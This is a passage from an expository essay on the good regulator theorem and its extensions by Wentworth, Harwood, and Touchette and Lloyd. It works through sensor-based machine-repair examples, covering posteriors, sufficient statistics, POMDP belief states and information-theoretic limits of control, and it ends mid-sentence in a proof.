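# Good regulator theorems with noisy observations and goals revealed after observation

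## The original theorem, posteriors and sufficient statistics

The good regulator theorem is a mathematical result about control. In cybernetics, a regulator is anything that acts on a system to limit variation in the outcome, such as a thermostat, an airport control tower, or the reflex that keeps a cow's blood warm. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970) argued that the designer of a really good regulator must build a model of the system. They expected the result to provide the basis for a "theoretical neurology", because a brain that regulates survival well would also have to model its surroundings.

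The theorem's title is better remembered than its details. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, cites the theorem as a proof that every good regulator must contain a model, counts a thermostat among the examples, and fully accepts the claim before turning to consciousness. The 1970 proof supports much less than that. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, reworked the theorem for a harder and more realistic case, in which a regulator receives noisy data about the system, must store that data, and learns its goal only later. In that case, under certain conditions, something close to the title's claim holds for the regulator's memory.

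### What Conant and Ashby proved

The proof involves the system's state S, the regulator's output R, and the outcome Z. A fixed, deterministic rule ψ determines the outcome Z = ψ(R, S). The states occur with fixed probabilities P(S), and in the proof a regulator is a table P(R | S) that gives the probability of each output in each state.

To compare regulators one needs a measure of success. Conant and Ashby mention the obvious candidate, keeping Z inside a set of good outcomes, but they settle on making the entropy of Z as low as possible, since entropy still applies when outcomes have names and no numerical scale (their example is the species of fish in a trawl). Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

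H(Z) = Σ P(z) log₂(1/P(z)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A certain outcome has entropy 0, a fair coin has 1 bit, and eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, emphasise a practical reading of the formula: the best unambiguous binary code for recording outcomes one at a time uses between H and H + 1 digits per outcome on average. This is why entropy can also measure how much a memory holds.

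Suppose a machine is faulty or sound with probability 1/2 each, and a regulator can repair it or leave it alone. The outcome Z is "right" if the regulator repairs a faulty machine or leaves a sound one alone, and "wrong" otherwise. If the regulator always repairs faulty machines and repairs sound ones with probability 1/2, the outcome is right with probability 3/4, and H(Z) is 0.811 bits. As the probability of repairing a sound machine falls from 1/2 to 0, the probability of the right outcome rises to 1 and the entropy falls to 0.

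Conant and Ashby's main lemma is this step in general form. If a regulator sometimes produces r₁ and sometimes r₂ in some state s, and these lead to different outcomes, it cannot be optimal. Shifting a little probability towards the output that leads to the more common outcome (or towards either, if the outcomes are equally common) makes the distribution of Z more uneven and so lowers its entropy. All the outputs that an optimal regulator ever produces in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Any remaining randomness makes no difference to Z, so one can keep a single output for each state and drop the others. This gives the theorem that the simplest optimal regulator produces R as a deterministic function of S, written R = h(S).

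Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem does not establish what its title claims, because it covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby concede this in their comments, calling the optimal regulators that are not models "unnecessarily complex". In their abstract, they also say that the regulator will be isomorphic with the system, which suggests a one-to-one correspondence, but h can send any number of states to the same output.

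A regulator can achieve low entropy and still get bad results. One that repairs every sound machine and neglects every faulty one gets the outcome wrong every time, so its outcome entropy is 0, the same as that of a regulator that is always right. Conant and Ashby's proof excludes such ties by assuming that all optimal regulators give the same distribution of outcomes. Harwood, in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), finds that the argument works without that assumption. Wentworth regards the choice of entropy as a matter of taste, and his own versions of the theorem maximise expected utility instead.

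### Wentworth's objections

Wentworth thinks the paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a piece of mathematics. His two complaints about the theorem itself concern what the regulator knows and the word "model".

The proof allows P(R | S) to be set freely for each state, which amounts to giving the regulator perfect knowledge of S. Conant and Ashby do discuss where a regulator's information comes from. They distinguish regulators that respond to an error after it occurs from regulators that respond to its cause, and they concentrate on the latter. A cow's brain can react when the blood cools, but its skin senses the cold air earlier, and responding to the skin's signal can in principle prevent any cooling. However, the proof does not cover regulators with incomplete information. Harwood gives the example of a system whose state is a string of ten bits, only five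 of which the regulator can read.

The proof fails when the regulator's data do not determine S exactly, because its lemma requires shifting probability in one state only. In the machine example, an unreliable sensor can give the same reading for a sound machine and a faulty one, so any change in the regulator's response to that reading shifts probability in both states.

The other complaint is that R = h(S) is a very weak relation to call modelling. A regulator that only copied the state of an enormously complicated system to its output would still count as a model of that system. A constant function also qualifies, though it is hard to see how a device that always does the same thing is modelling anything. For example, if repairs were free and always left the machine working, the regulator could repair every machine regardless of its condition, with zero entropy and no needless randomness.

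Conant and Ashby knew that "model" was hard to define. Their paper considers a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a subway map and several abstract definitions, and finds no natural boundary between models and everything else. They admit that one could seemingly make a claim like theirs true just by adjusting the definitions, then choose a definition under which the theorem holds. Wentworth's complaint seems to me correct as a reading of the paper. Doubts about the theorem's usefulness also come from outside his circle. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) credits the theorem as an inspiration but judges that its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

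Harwood adds that the theorem concerns only which outputs go with which states, and places no constraint on how the regulator works inside.

### The variables of the larger problem

Wentworth's version of the problem adds three variables. X is the first observation, the noisy data about S that the regulator receives before it knows its goal. M is the memory, whatever the regulator keeps of X. Y is later information that determines which goal the regulator must serve.

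A causal diagram of these quantities has an arrow wherever one directly influences another. An arrow runs from S to X, because the state of the system affects the data, and another runs from X to M. M and Y both have arrows into R, but X does not, so the regulator can use X only through M when it acts. S, R and Y all have arrows into Z, because the outcome depends on the state, the output and which goal came up. Nothing points into Y, so learning the goal gives no extra evidence about the state. The diagram behind the 1970 proof is much smaller, with arrows from S to R and from both of them to Z.

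### Three sensors and four posteriors

The machine from the earlier example is still faulty or sound with probability 1/2 each, but the regulator can no longer inspect it directly. Instead, it reads three sensors, each of which raises an alarm with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.2 if it is sound. Given the machine's condition, the sensors err independently. X consists of all three readings, so it has eight possible values.

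The posterior, written P(S | X), is the probability distribution over the state once one knows the observation. Bayes' theorem gives it:

P(faulty | x) = P(x | faulty) P(faulty) / [P(x | faulty) P(faulty) + P(x | sound) P(sound)].

Suppose the first two sensors raise alarms and the third stays silent. A faulty machine produces this reading with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and a sound one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The prior probabilities are equal and cancel, so the posterior probability that the machine is faulty is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8. This posterior would be the same if the first or second sensor were the silent one, because the same three numbers would be multiplied in a different order.

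The odds of a fault start at 1 to 1. Each alarm multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each silence divides them by 4. After k alarms and 3 − k silences the odds are 4^(2k−3), so the eight readings give only four posteriors.

| Alarms (k) | Number of readings | Probability of each such reading if faulty | Probability of each such reading if sound | Overall probability of k | Posterior for "faulty" |
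|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.512 | 0.26 | 1/65 ≈ 0.015 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.032 | 0.128 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.128 | 0.032 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.26 | 64/65 ≈ 0.985 |

### Why the number of alarms is enough

Statisticians would call k a sufficient statistic. A statistic is any function of the data, such as an average or a count, and it is sufficient if it is as informative as the full data about the quantity of interest. Formally, once the value of the statistic is known, the distribution of the data does not depend on the true state. Cosma Shalizi's notes on *Sufficient Statistics* (2025) trace the idea to R. A. Fisher in the 1920s.

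The count k is a sufficient statistic. Given exactly one alarm, each of the three sensors has probability 1/3 of having raised it, whether the machine is faulty (0.032 out of 0.096) or sound (0.128 out of 0.384). Knowing which sensor raised it therefore adds no evidence about the machine's condition. Grünwald and Vitányi work through the general case, in which the number of ones in a series of independent yes-or-no trials is sufficient for the unknown probability of a one.

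A majority vote fails the test because it lumps two alarms together with three, even though their posteriors differ (0.8 and 0.985). We can measure the loss with mutual information, the average amount by which an observation reduces the entropy of S. Before any reading, S has 1 bit of entropy. The full reading removes 0.594 bits on average, and k removes exactly the same amount, but the majority vote removes only 0.518.

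A summary can be sufficient and still contain unnecessary information, as the full reading does. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic, so it contains nothing unnecessary. The pair "k, and whether the first sensor raised an alarm" is sufficient but not minimal. k alone is minimal, because merging readings with different values of k would merge different posteriors and lose information about the machine. The full reading has an entropy of 2.76 bits, and k has an entropy of 2.00 bits. The remaining 0.76 bits specify which sensor disagreed with the other two.

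None of this is peculiar to alarms. For any pair of random variables, the function that takes each observation to its posterior is a minimal sufficient statistic, a standard fact that *A Bayesian approach to compatibility, improvement, and pooling of quantum states* (2011) sets out in almost the form needed here. The argument has two halves:

- **The posterior is sufficient.** Collect all the observations that give a fault some particular probability q. Someone who knows only that the observation was in this collection should also assign q, since every member of it would have led there. Knowing the posterior is as good as knowing the observation.
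- **The posterior is minimal.** Let T be any sufficient statistic, and suppose that T takes the same value on two observations x and x′. Because T preserves everything the data reveal about S, the posterior given x equals the posterior given that value of T, which equals the posterior given x′. So T never merges observations with different posteriors, and one can always work out the posterior from T.

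For continuous data, the statement may fail on a set of observations with total probability zero. *Likelihood-Free Adaptive Bayesian Inference via Nonparametric Distribution Matching* (2025) proves a version with this qualification.

The prior probability of a fault affects the posteriors but not the grouping. If only one machine in ten were faulty, the posterior would be about 0.31 instead of 0.8 after two alarms, and about 0.88 after three, but the eight readings would still fall into the same four groups. *Conditioning on posterior samples for flexible frequentist goodness-of-fit testing* (2025) gives the general reason: as long as the prior rules out no state, the posterior depends on the data only through the likelihoods (the probabilities of the data under each state), which are minimal sufficient.

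The summary can also take any format. A memory M could hold the number k, the posterior to three decimal places, or one of four arbitrary colours. Each would be a minimal sufficient statistic if it assigned the same value to two readings exactly when their posteriors were equal.

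## Noisy observations with one goal fixed in advance

Before turning to goals that change, Wentworth considers a regulator that has a single goal, known from the start, and observes the system S only through a noisy variable X. It acts as soon as X arrives, so it needs no memory and gets no later information. He shows that the simplest optimal regulator's action depends on X only through the posterior P(S | X). The short proof removes the 1970 theorem's assumption that the regulator observes the system perfectly.

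### Why the posterior is enough

A utility function u(z) assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The regulator is now a table P(R | X) with one row for each possible observation, and the problem is to fill in the rows so that expected utility is as high as possible. Let U(r, s) be the average utility of output r when the system is in state s. Then

E[u(Z)] = Σₓ P(x) Σᵣ P(r | x) V(r, x), where V(r, x) = Σₛ P(s | x) U(r, s).

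V(r, x) is the expected utility of output r for a regulator that has observed x.

Changing the row for one observation changes only that observation's term in the sum. So one can maximise expected utility separately for each x, by giving probability only to the outputs with the highest V(r, x). The 1970 lemma fails when observations are noisy, but this argument still holds because V(r, x) already averages over the states possible given x.

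V(r, x) depends on the observation x only through the posterior P(s | x). If x and x′ have the same posterior, then V(r, x) = V(r, x′) for every output r, so the same outputs are best for both observations. In the machine example, the three readings with two alarms all give a posterior of 0.8 for a fault, so the same outputs are best for all three.

If that decision has only one best output, an optimal regulator must choose it every time. If several outputs tie, the regulator could choose one after x and another after x′ and still be optimal. Wentworth excludes this by requiring that the regulator contain no needless variation, meaning that it responds the same way to identical problems. Its response is then a function of the posterior alone. When X determines S exactly, the posterior puts all its probability on one state, so the response is a function of S, as in the 1970 theorem.

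Without the assumption about needless variation, the theorem would establish only that at least one optimal regulator acts as a function of the posterior, and many others might not. Suppose that two equally good technicians can repair the machine, and that the regulator sends one of them if the first sensor raised an alarm and the other if it did not. This regulator is optimal, but its output depends on which sensor raised the alarm, a detail that the posterior omits. The one-goal problem does not penalise this extra variation, so the preference for simplicity has to be added as a separate assumption, as it was in Conant and Ashby's paper. A limit on memory would justify it, and Wentworth introduces one in the version with changing goals.

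*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* stresses that this result, like the 1970 theorem, concerns only the regulator's behaviour. A few logic gates that take a majority vote of the three sensors can behave exactly like a computer that applies Bayes' theorem and picks the more likely state.

### Belief states in control theory

Control theorists have long used a version of this argument for problems that unfold over time. Their standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process. In it, a hidden state changes from step to step, partly at random and partly in response to the controller's actions, and the controller receives only noisy observations of it. The belief state b is the posterior over the hidden state given the whole history of actions and observations. After an action a and a new observation o, Bayes' theorem gives the next belief:

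b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum predicts where the system has moved, and the factor in front corrects the prediction in the light of the observation.

Suppose one alarm sounds in the evening, so the regulator's belief in a fault is 0.2, and it leaves the machine alone. Overnight, a working machine develops a fault with probability 0.1, and a faulty one stays faulty. The belief rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. In the morning, two of the three sensors raise an alarm, which multiplies the odds of a fault by 4 and raises the belief to 0.61. This calculation uses only the belief from the evening, so the regulator can discard the old readings.

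*Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits Åström (1965) with the result that a controller in the standard model can do as well using only the belief state as using the full history. As in Wentworth's proof, the reason is that, given the actions still to come, the future depends on the past only through the current hidden state. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore pose the same problem from then on, so one can treat the belief as the state of a new problem in which the controller observes the state perfectly.

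This shows that a controller can use the belief state, but not that it must. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* defines a broader class of "sufficient information states", summaries that the controller can update at each step and that preserve what matters for optimal control. This class includes the belief and the complete history, and may include simpler summaries. In worst-case control, where the designer guards against the most harmful disturbance and assigns no probabilities, the set of states consistent with the data replaces the belief. *Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems* (2022) notes that this set always works, but that more general conditions can identify simpler summaries in special cases, such as systems whose state the controller observes perfectly.

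The belief is a whole probability distribution, which may take a lot of computation and memory, so engineers often want something smaller. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) describes controllers that replace the belief with a finite internal state, which summarises only part of the history. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) discusses summaries that make a problem easier to solve, with a bounded loss in performance.

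For some objectives, the ordinary belief state is not enough. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) derives a different statistic for a controller that must keep a system inside a safe set for a given number of steps, and suggests that the belief state may be insufficient. Success depends on the whole path, and a belief about where the system is now omits whether it has already left the safe set and come back. Wentworth's theorem avoids this problem by defining S to include everything that, together with the output, determines the outcome. In the safety problem, S would have to include a record of any earlier exit from the safe set.

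### How little a single task may need

Suppose the regulator's only task is to name the machine's condition, with utility 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The best answer is "faulty" when the posterior probability of a fault exceeds 1/2, which happens after two or three alarms. A majority vote is therefore optimal. It is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

and a regulator that knew the exact posterior would do no better. One bit is therefore enough for this task, although the vote merges the four posteriors into two groups.

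Other tasks merge the posteriors differently. If missing a fault is nine times as bad as a needless repair, the regulator should repair whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 0.1, so a single alarm is enough. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/101. The probability of a fault is higher than that even when all three sensors are silent, so the regulator should repair every machine and can ignore the sensors. A task may also offer a third option, such as an inspection. Suppose a correct answer has utility 1, a wrong one 0, and the inspection always 0.9. The regulator should then choose the inspection after one or two alarms, when its own answer would be right with probability only 0.8.

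| Task | 0 alarms | 1 alarm | 2 alarms | 3 alarms | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the state | sound | sound | faulty | faulty | 1.00 bit |
| Missed fault costs 9 times a needless repair | leave | repair | repair | repair | 0.83 bits |
| Missed fault costs 100 times a needless repair | repair | repair | repair | repair | 0 bits |
| Name the state or inspect | sound | inspect | inspect | faulty | 1.52 bits |

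All four regulators satisfy Wentworth's theorem, including the one that ignores its sensors, because a constant is also a function of the posterior. The theorem forbids the regulator to react to irrelevant details of X, but allows it to react the same way to different posteriors. The same pattern appears in the control literature. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* describes an approach that treats optimal decisions as a division of the space of beliefs into regions, with the same decision throughout each region.

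A single task can require the whole posterior if its outputs are fine-grained enough. For example, if the regulator must state a probability and is penalized by the squared error, its best output is the posterior itself. A single task cannot require the whole posterior if it only offers a choice between a few actions, such as repairing or leaving alone. Wentworth's later theorem relies on the regulator not knowing which of several tasks it will face.

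### Entropy as the objective

Conant and Ashby scored a regulator by the entropy of the outcome Z, and Wentworth was unsure whether his argument carried over to that measure. Expected utility is a weighted sum of the expected utilities given each observation, but entropy depends on the overall distribution of Z. Z can be predictable given each observation and still have high entropy overall.

In the sensor example, which response to two alarms gives the lower outcome entropy depends on what the regulator would have done after readings that never occurred. Let Z record whether the regulator names the machine's condition correctly. If it answers every other reading by majority vote, answering "faulty" to two alarms gives an entropy of 0.482 bits and answering "sound" gives 0.808. If it answers every other reading with the opposite of the majority vote, the two values are swapped. A utility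 maximiser who wants correct answers would say "faulty" in either case.

Wentworth compared this to the problems of embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. In January 2025, Alfred Harwood showed in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the theorem still holds despite the interaction. His version also allows the outcome to be partly random once the state and the output have settled, which the 1970 proof did not.

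The proof relies on the concavity of entropy. If one draws from distribution A with probability q and from distribution B otherwise, the entropy of the result is at least the weighted average of the two entropies:

H(qA + (1 − q)B) ≥ q H(A) + (1 − q) H(B).

The two sides are equal only if A and B are the same or q is 0 or 1.

Take a regulator that, after some observation x₀, produces output rₐ with probability q and r_b with probability 1 − q. Hold its responses to all other observations fixed. Let Qₐ be the overall distribution of Z if the regulator always produced rₐ after x₀, and Q_b the distribution if it always produced r_b. The actual distribution of Z is the mixture qQₐ + (1 − q)Q_b. Harwood goes through the possible cases:

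- If Qₐ has lower entropy than Q_b, always producing rₐ beats any mixture.
- If Q_b has lower entropy, always producing r_b does.
- If the entropies are equal but the distributions differ, either pure choice beats any mixture.
- If the distributions are identical, the choice of q makes no difference.

So a regulator that achieves the lowest possible outcome entropy randomises only between outputs that lead to the same distribution of outcomes. If we also exclude needless randomness, as Conant and Ashby did, R is a deterministic function of X.

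It remains to show that R depends on X only through the posterior. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have the same posterior, but the regulator responds to them with different outputs r₁ and r₂. Because the posteriors are the same, Z has the same distribution as it would if the regulator could not tell x₁ from x₂ and chose between r₁ and r₂ at random, with probabilities proportional to those of x₁ and x₂. Because entropy is concave, using one of the two outputs for both observations would give lower entropy, unless both outputs lead to the same distribution of outcomes, in which case the regulator has no need to use different ones.

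The readings with two alarms illustrate the second step. Suppose the regulator follows a majority vote, except that it answers "sound" for one of the three readings with two alarms. The outcome entropy is then 0.615 bits. Answering "faulty" for all three gives 0.482 bits, and answering "sound" for all three gives 0.808. The average of these two figures, weighted 2/3 and 1/3, is 0.591 bits, just below the inconsistent regulator's 0.615.

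Harwood avoids the interaction by starting with a regulator that is already optimal instead of searching for one. Harwood keeps most of it fixed and shows that certain features would leave room for improvement, so an optimal regulator cannot have them. Finding the optimum may still require searching over all the responses together. For the sensors there are two optima, the majority vote and its exact reverse.

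### Low entropy and regulation

The reversed vote is wrong 89.6% of the time, which lends some support to an objection in the comments on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. The commenter points out that a narrow distribution of Z may be centred on the wrong value, and doubts that anyone would call this regulation. A room thermostat holds whatever temperature its user sets, without modelling or learning. On this view, the theorem doesn't cover thermostats or the rest of control theory. The commenter also objects that the set-up leaves out time and that the regulator never observes Z.

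Harwood accepts much of this. He describes the set-up as a toy model, expects it to be useless for most practical control problems, and says that "regulator" is used loosely in the old cybernetics literature. He replies that the regulator does not need to see Z, because it can predict the outcome if it knows how the system works. For systems that change continuously, he points to the internal model principle, a similar result in control theory.

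He defends entropy by arguing that reducing it is often necessary for reaching a goal, though never sufficient. A thermostat could achieve an average of 25°C with temperatures spread evenly between −25°C and 75°C, but a better one would keep them close to 25°C. The commenter replies that a worse thermostat could hold the room just as steadily at 40°C.

The objection is valid against the word "regulator" but doesn't affect the mathematics. It is also a reason to prefer the utility version, in which the designer specifies which outcomes count as good. The entropy version has the advantage that outcome entropy and the regulator's information about the system are both measured in bits, so one can compare them directly, even for regulators that are far from optimal.

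### How much information a given reduction requires

The theorems so far describe only optimal regulators. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) gives a limit on the performance of any regulator. Touchette and Lloyd agree that control requires more than low entropy, but they treat the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control.

Some reduction requires no information at all. If a system settles into the same state whatever anyone does, its entropy falls without help. Touchette and Lloyd therefore compare regulators with blind ones, whose output is independent of the state; a hand brake is one of their examples. Let B be the largest entropy reduction that any blind regulator can achieve, starting from any initial distribution of states. In the notation used here, their inequality is

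H(S) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(S; R),

where Z is the state of the system after the regulator has acted, and I(S; R) is the mutual information between the initial state and the regulator's output. If a regulator reduces entropy by more than B, its output must carry information about the state, and at least as many bits as the excess. Since the output can contain no more information about S than the observation behind it, the same lower limit applies to X, and to any memory between X and R.

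Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove this by considering each regulator output r separately. When the regulator produces r, the state has the distribution P(S | r), and the system reacts just as it would to a blind regulator that always produced r, with the state starting from that distribution. So the entropy falls by at most B. Averaging over the outputs gives H(Z | R) ≥ H(S | R) − B. Since H(Z) ≥ H(Z | R) and I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R) by definition, the inequality follows.

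A guessing game illustrates the size of these quantities. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and the player enters a guess. If the guess matches, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have low entropy.

A player who sees nothing can always guess 11111. This moves the probability of that string onto 00000 and lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees some of the digits can copy those and guess ones for the rest. Across all starting distributions, the most a blind player can lower the entropy is 1 bit, so B = 1. A fixed guess merges at most two strings into one, which removes at most 1 bit, and guessing 11111 removes the full bit if the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111 with equal probability.

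| Digits seen | Entropy of the output (bits) | Reduction from 5 bits | Least information implied by the inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The inequality holds in every row but is often weak. It doesn't show that a player with three digits has seen anything, and it implies only 1.17 bits of information for a player with four. A different test can give a stronger bound. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the starting entropy is 4 bits, the four-digit player always guesses correctly, and the inequality implies at least 3 bits of information.

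Touchette and Lloyd summarise their result by saying that each bit gathered can lower the entropy by at most one additional bit. In the game, however, the fifth digit lowers the entropy by 2.83 bits, far more than the digits before it. This is consistent with their result, because the regulator's total information limits the total reduction beyond the blind baseline, not the reduction from each successive bit.

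The baseline must also cover every starting distribution. Suppose the computer picks its string from only two, with equal probability, and a wrong guess makes it output one of the other 31 strings at random. The starting entropy is 1 bit. A player who knows the string uses 1 bit of information to reduce the entropy to 0. A blind player is wrong half the time and raises it to 3.48 bits, a reduction of −2.48 bits. With −2.48 as the baseline, the inequality would limit the informed player's reduction to −1.48 bits, but that player achieves 1 bit. The correct baseline is 0, which a blind player reaches when the computer always picks the same string. The limit is then 1 bit, which the informed player exactly meets.

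The machine example meets it too. No blind regulator can reduce the entropy, because a fixed answer only relabels "faulty" and "sound" as "right" and "wrong". The majority vote lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.482 bits, a reduction equal to its mutual information with the machine's condition. Touchette and Lloyd analyze an equivalent case in which a controller with an unreliable sensor decides whether to flip a binary digit.

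Their example of proportional control, in which the size of the correction depends on the measured error, shows how the limit relates to the posterior. Suppose a room's temperature deviates from its target by a normally distributed amount, and the thermometer adds an independent error with the same variance. The reading carries half a bit of information about the deviation. A controller that corrects by the full reading cancels the deviation but adds the thermometer's error, so the room's temperature varies as much as before and its entropy doesn't fall. Correcting by half the reading halves the variance, which lowers the entropy by half a bit and meets the limit. In general, if the deviation has variance P and the error has variance N, the correction should be P/(P + N) times the reading, which is the posterior mean of the deviation. A controller that applies this correction meets the limit,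 and it only needs to multiply the reading by a fixed number.

### Goals other than low entropy

If expected utility simply replaces entropy in the inequality, the information term adds nothing. A regulator's expected improvement is an average over pairs of a state and an output, so it can't exceed the improvement for the best single pair. A blind regulator can achieve that improvement if it may choose its starting distribution. This argument doesn't apply to entropy because entropy is concave, whereas expected utility is linear. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to more general convex cost functions.

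A 2026 result from Dovetail Research, an agent theory group that includes Harwood, replaces the aim of low entropy with a goal distribution. For each state s, the goal G(z | s) gives the probability that each outcome z should have. Some goals require high entropy. For example, a poker player with a fairly strong hand should sometimes raise, sometimes call and sometimes fold, because opponents can exploit any fixed habit.

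The regulator's loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the goal and what actually happens:

L = Σₛ P(s) Σ_z G(z | s) log₂[G(z | s) / P(z | s)].

The loss is 0 if the regulator meets the goal exactly, and it grows as the regulator gives too little probability to outcomes the goal requires. If the goal is certain success in every state, the loss in each state is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of success in that state.

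Let L₀ be the smallest loss that any blind regulator can achieve. If a regulator meets the goal exactly, then I(S; R) ≥ L₀. To prove this, we compare the regulator with a blind copy that chooses outputs at random, independently of the state, with the same overall frequencies. The mutual information I(S; R) is the average divergence between the original's outputs and the copy's. The system then turns outputs into outcomes, and this step cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between their outcomes is at most I(S; R). Since the original's outcomes match the goal, this divergence is the copy's loss, which is at least L₀ because the copy is blind.

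Suppose it rains with probability 1/2, and someone may go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. The goal is always to go out with an umbrella if it rains and without one if it is dry. Without information about the weather, the best policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which succeeds half the time in either kind of weather and gives L₀ = 1 bit. Anyone who always succeeds must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the rain. Always taking the umbrella also succeeds half the time overall, but its loss is infinite because it never succeeds on a dry day. This infinite loss results from the chosen measure and accounts for some of the bound's strength.

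Touchette and Lloyd's inequality gives no useful lower bound on the regulator's information here. A person with no information about the weather can stay at home every day, which makes the outcome always failure and reduces its entropy by a full bit. Someone who is suitably equipped 99% of the time reduces it by only 0.92 bits, even though no one could do so well without information about the weather. The goal-based inequality does imply that this person has such information. For regulators that come close to the goal without meeting it, the goal-based inequality needs a correction term, which disappears when the loss is 0.

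The goal-based baseline is also easier to compute, because it uses the actual distribution of states, while Touchette and Lloyd's baseline requires a search over all distributions. An iterative procedure that starts from a regulator choosing all outputs with equal probability will converge to L₀, provided that in each state some output gives a positive probability to every outcome the goal requires.

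A regulator that always named the machine's condition correctly would need 1 bit of information about it. The three sensors supply only 0.594 bits, so by the inequality, no decision rule using them could always be correct. Both inequalities measure information about the current state, not knowledge of how the system works. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much an optimal policy reveals about the environment's dynamics.

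## Goals revealed after observation: the theorem and its proof

A regulator with one known task can store its decision and discard the evidence. If it only has to name the machine's condition, it can record the majority vote and discard the three readings. This doesn't work when the task is revealed after the observation, because the regulator must choose what to store before the task determines which differences matter. Wentworth's two-stage theorem covers this case. He proved it in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* and called it the Gooder Regulator Theorem in a later post, *Some Existing Selection Theorems*. Under four conditions, the smallest memory that still allows optimal action distinguishes two observations exactly when they lead to different posteriors.

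### The two-stage problem

The regulator stores a function of the first observation X as its memory M. It then learns from Y which game it is playing and chooses its output R based on M and Y. A utility function u scores the outcome Z, which depends on the state, the output and the game.

A game is a rule for how outputs and states lead to outcomes. Let U_y(r, s) be the average utility of output r in state s when the game is y. In Wentworth's equations, u stays fixed and only the game changes, so Y need not be a new goal. The theorem also covers a regulator that always has the same aim, such as making money, but does not yet know what opportunities it will get.

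In the machine example, Y can be a price. The regulator reads the three sensors and stores its memory. Someone then offers it a ticket that pays 1 if the machine is faulty and nothing if it is sound. The price is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, each with probability 1/3, and is independent of the machine's condition. If p is the posterior probability of a fault, buying at price y earns an expected profit of p − y and refusing earns 0, so the regulator should buy whenever p is greater than y.

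Wentworth lists four conditions:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
2. Information arrives in two rounds, and the regulator has to keep what it needs from X until it acts.
3. Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as possible while still allowing optimal decisions.
4. The set of goals is rich. Whenever two observations have different posteriors, the optimal output differs between them in at least one game.

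"Optimal" here means performing as well as a regulator that had kept all of X. The third condition therefore lets the regulator save memory only where doing so doesn't worsen its performance.

The fourth condition requires only one game per pair of posteriors, and the game can differ from pair to pair. A game in which the state affects the score may still fail the condition. Suppose the regulator had to pay a fine for every faulty machine, whatever the regulator did. The fine would make its profit depend on the machine's condition but give it no reason to remember anything, because the fine would not change any decision.

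### The proof

Suppose first that the regulator could keep all of X. Its expected utility would be

E[u(Z)] = Σₓ P(x) Σ_y P(y) Σᵣ P(r | x, y) V_y(r, x), where V_y(r, x) = Σₛ P(s | x) U_y(r, s).

This is the formula from the one-goal problem with an extra sum over games. As before, the regulator can maximise each term separately. For each observation x, it needs a strategy, which lists the best output for every game. With limited storage, it is optimal only if it can reproduce this strategy from M. Wentworth assumes that each combination of observation and game has a single best output. He says the conclusion still holds without this assumption, but one then has to track sets of optimal strategies.

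Take two observations x and x′ with the same posterior. Then V_y(r, x) = V_y(r, x′) for every output and every game, so both observations call for the same strategy. Suppose the regulator nevertheless stores them as two different memory values, m and m′. Any other observation stored as m or m′ must call for the same strategy too, or the regulator would already be making mistakes. It can therefore replace m and m′ with a single value and leave all its decisions unchanged. If the two values had probabilities a and b, the change lowers the entropy of M by

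(a + b) h(a/(a + b)),

where h(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability q. This amount is positive whenever both values can occur. A memory that contains as little information as possible must therefore have M(x) = M(x′).

Now suppose that two observations x and x′ have different posteriors but the regulator stores them as the same value. Because the set of goals is rich, there is some game in which x and x′ have different best outputs. In that game, the regulator has the same M and the same Y after either observation, so it must respond in the same way. Its response is therefore suboptimal after at least one of them. Since x, x′ and the game all have positive probability, its expected utility is below the optimum. An optimal regulator must therefore have M(x) ≠ M(x′).

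Putting the two arguments together,

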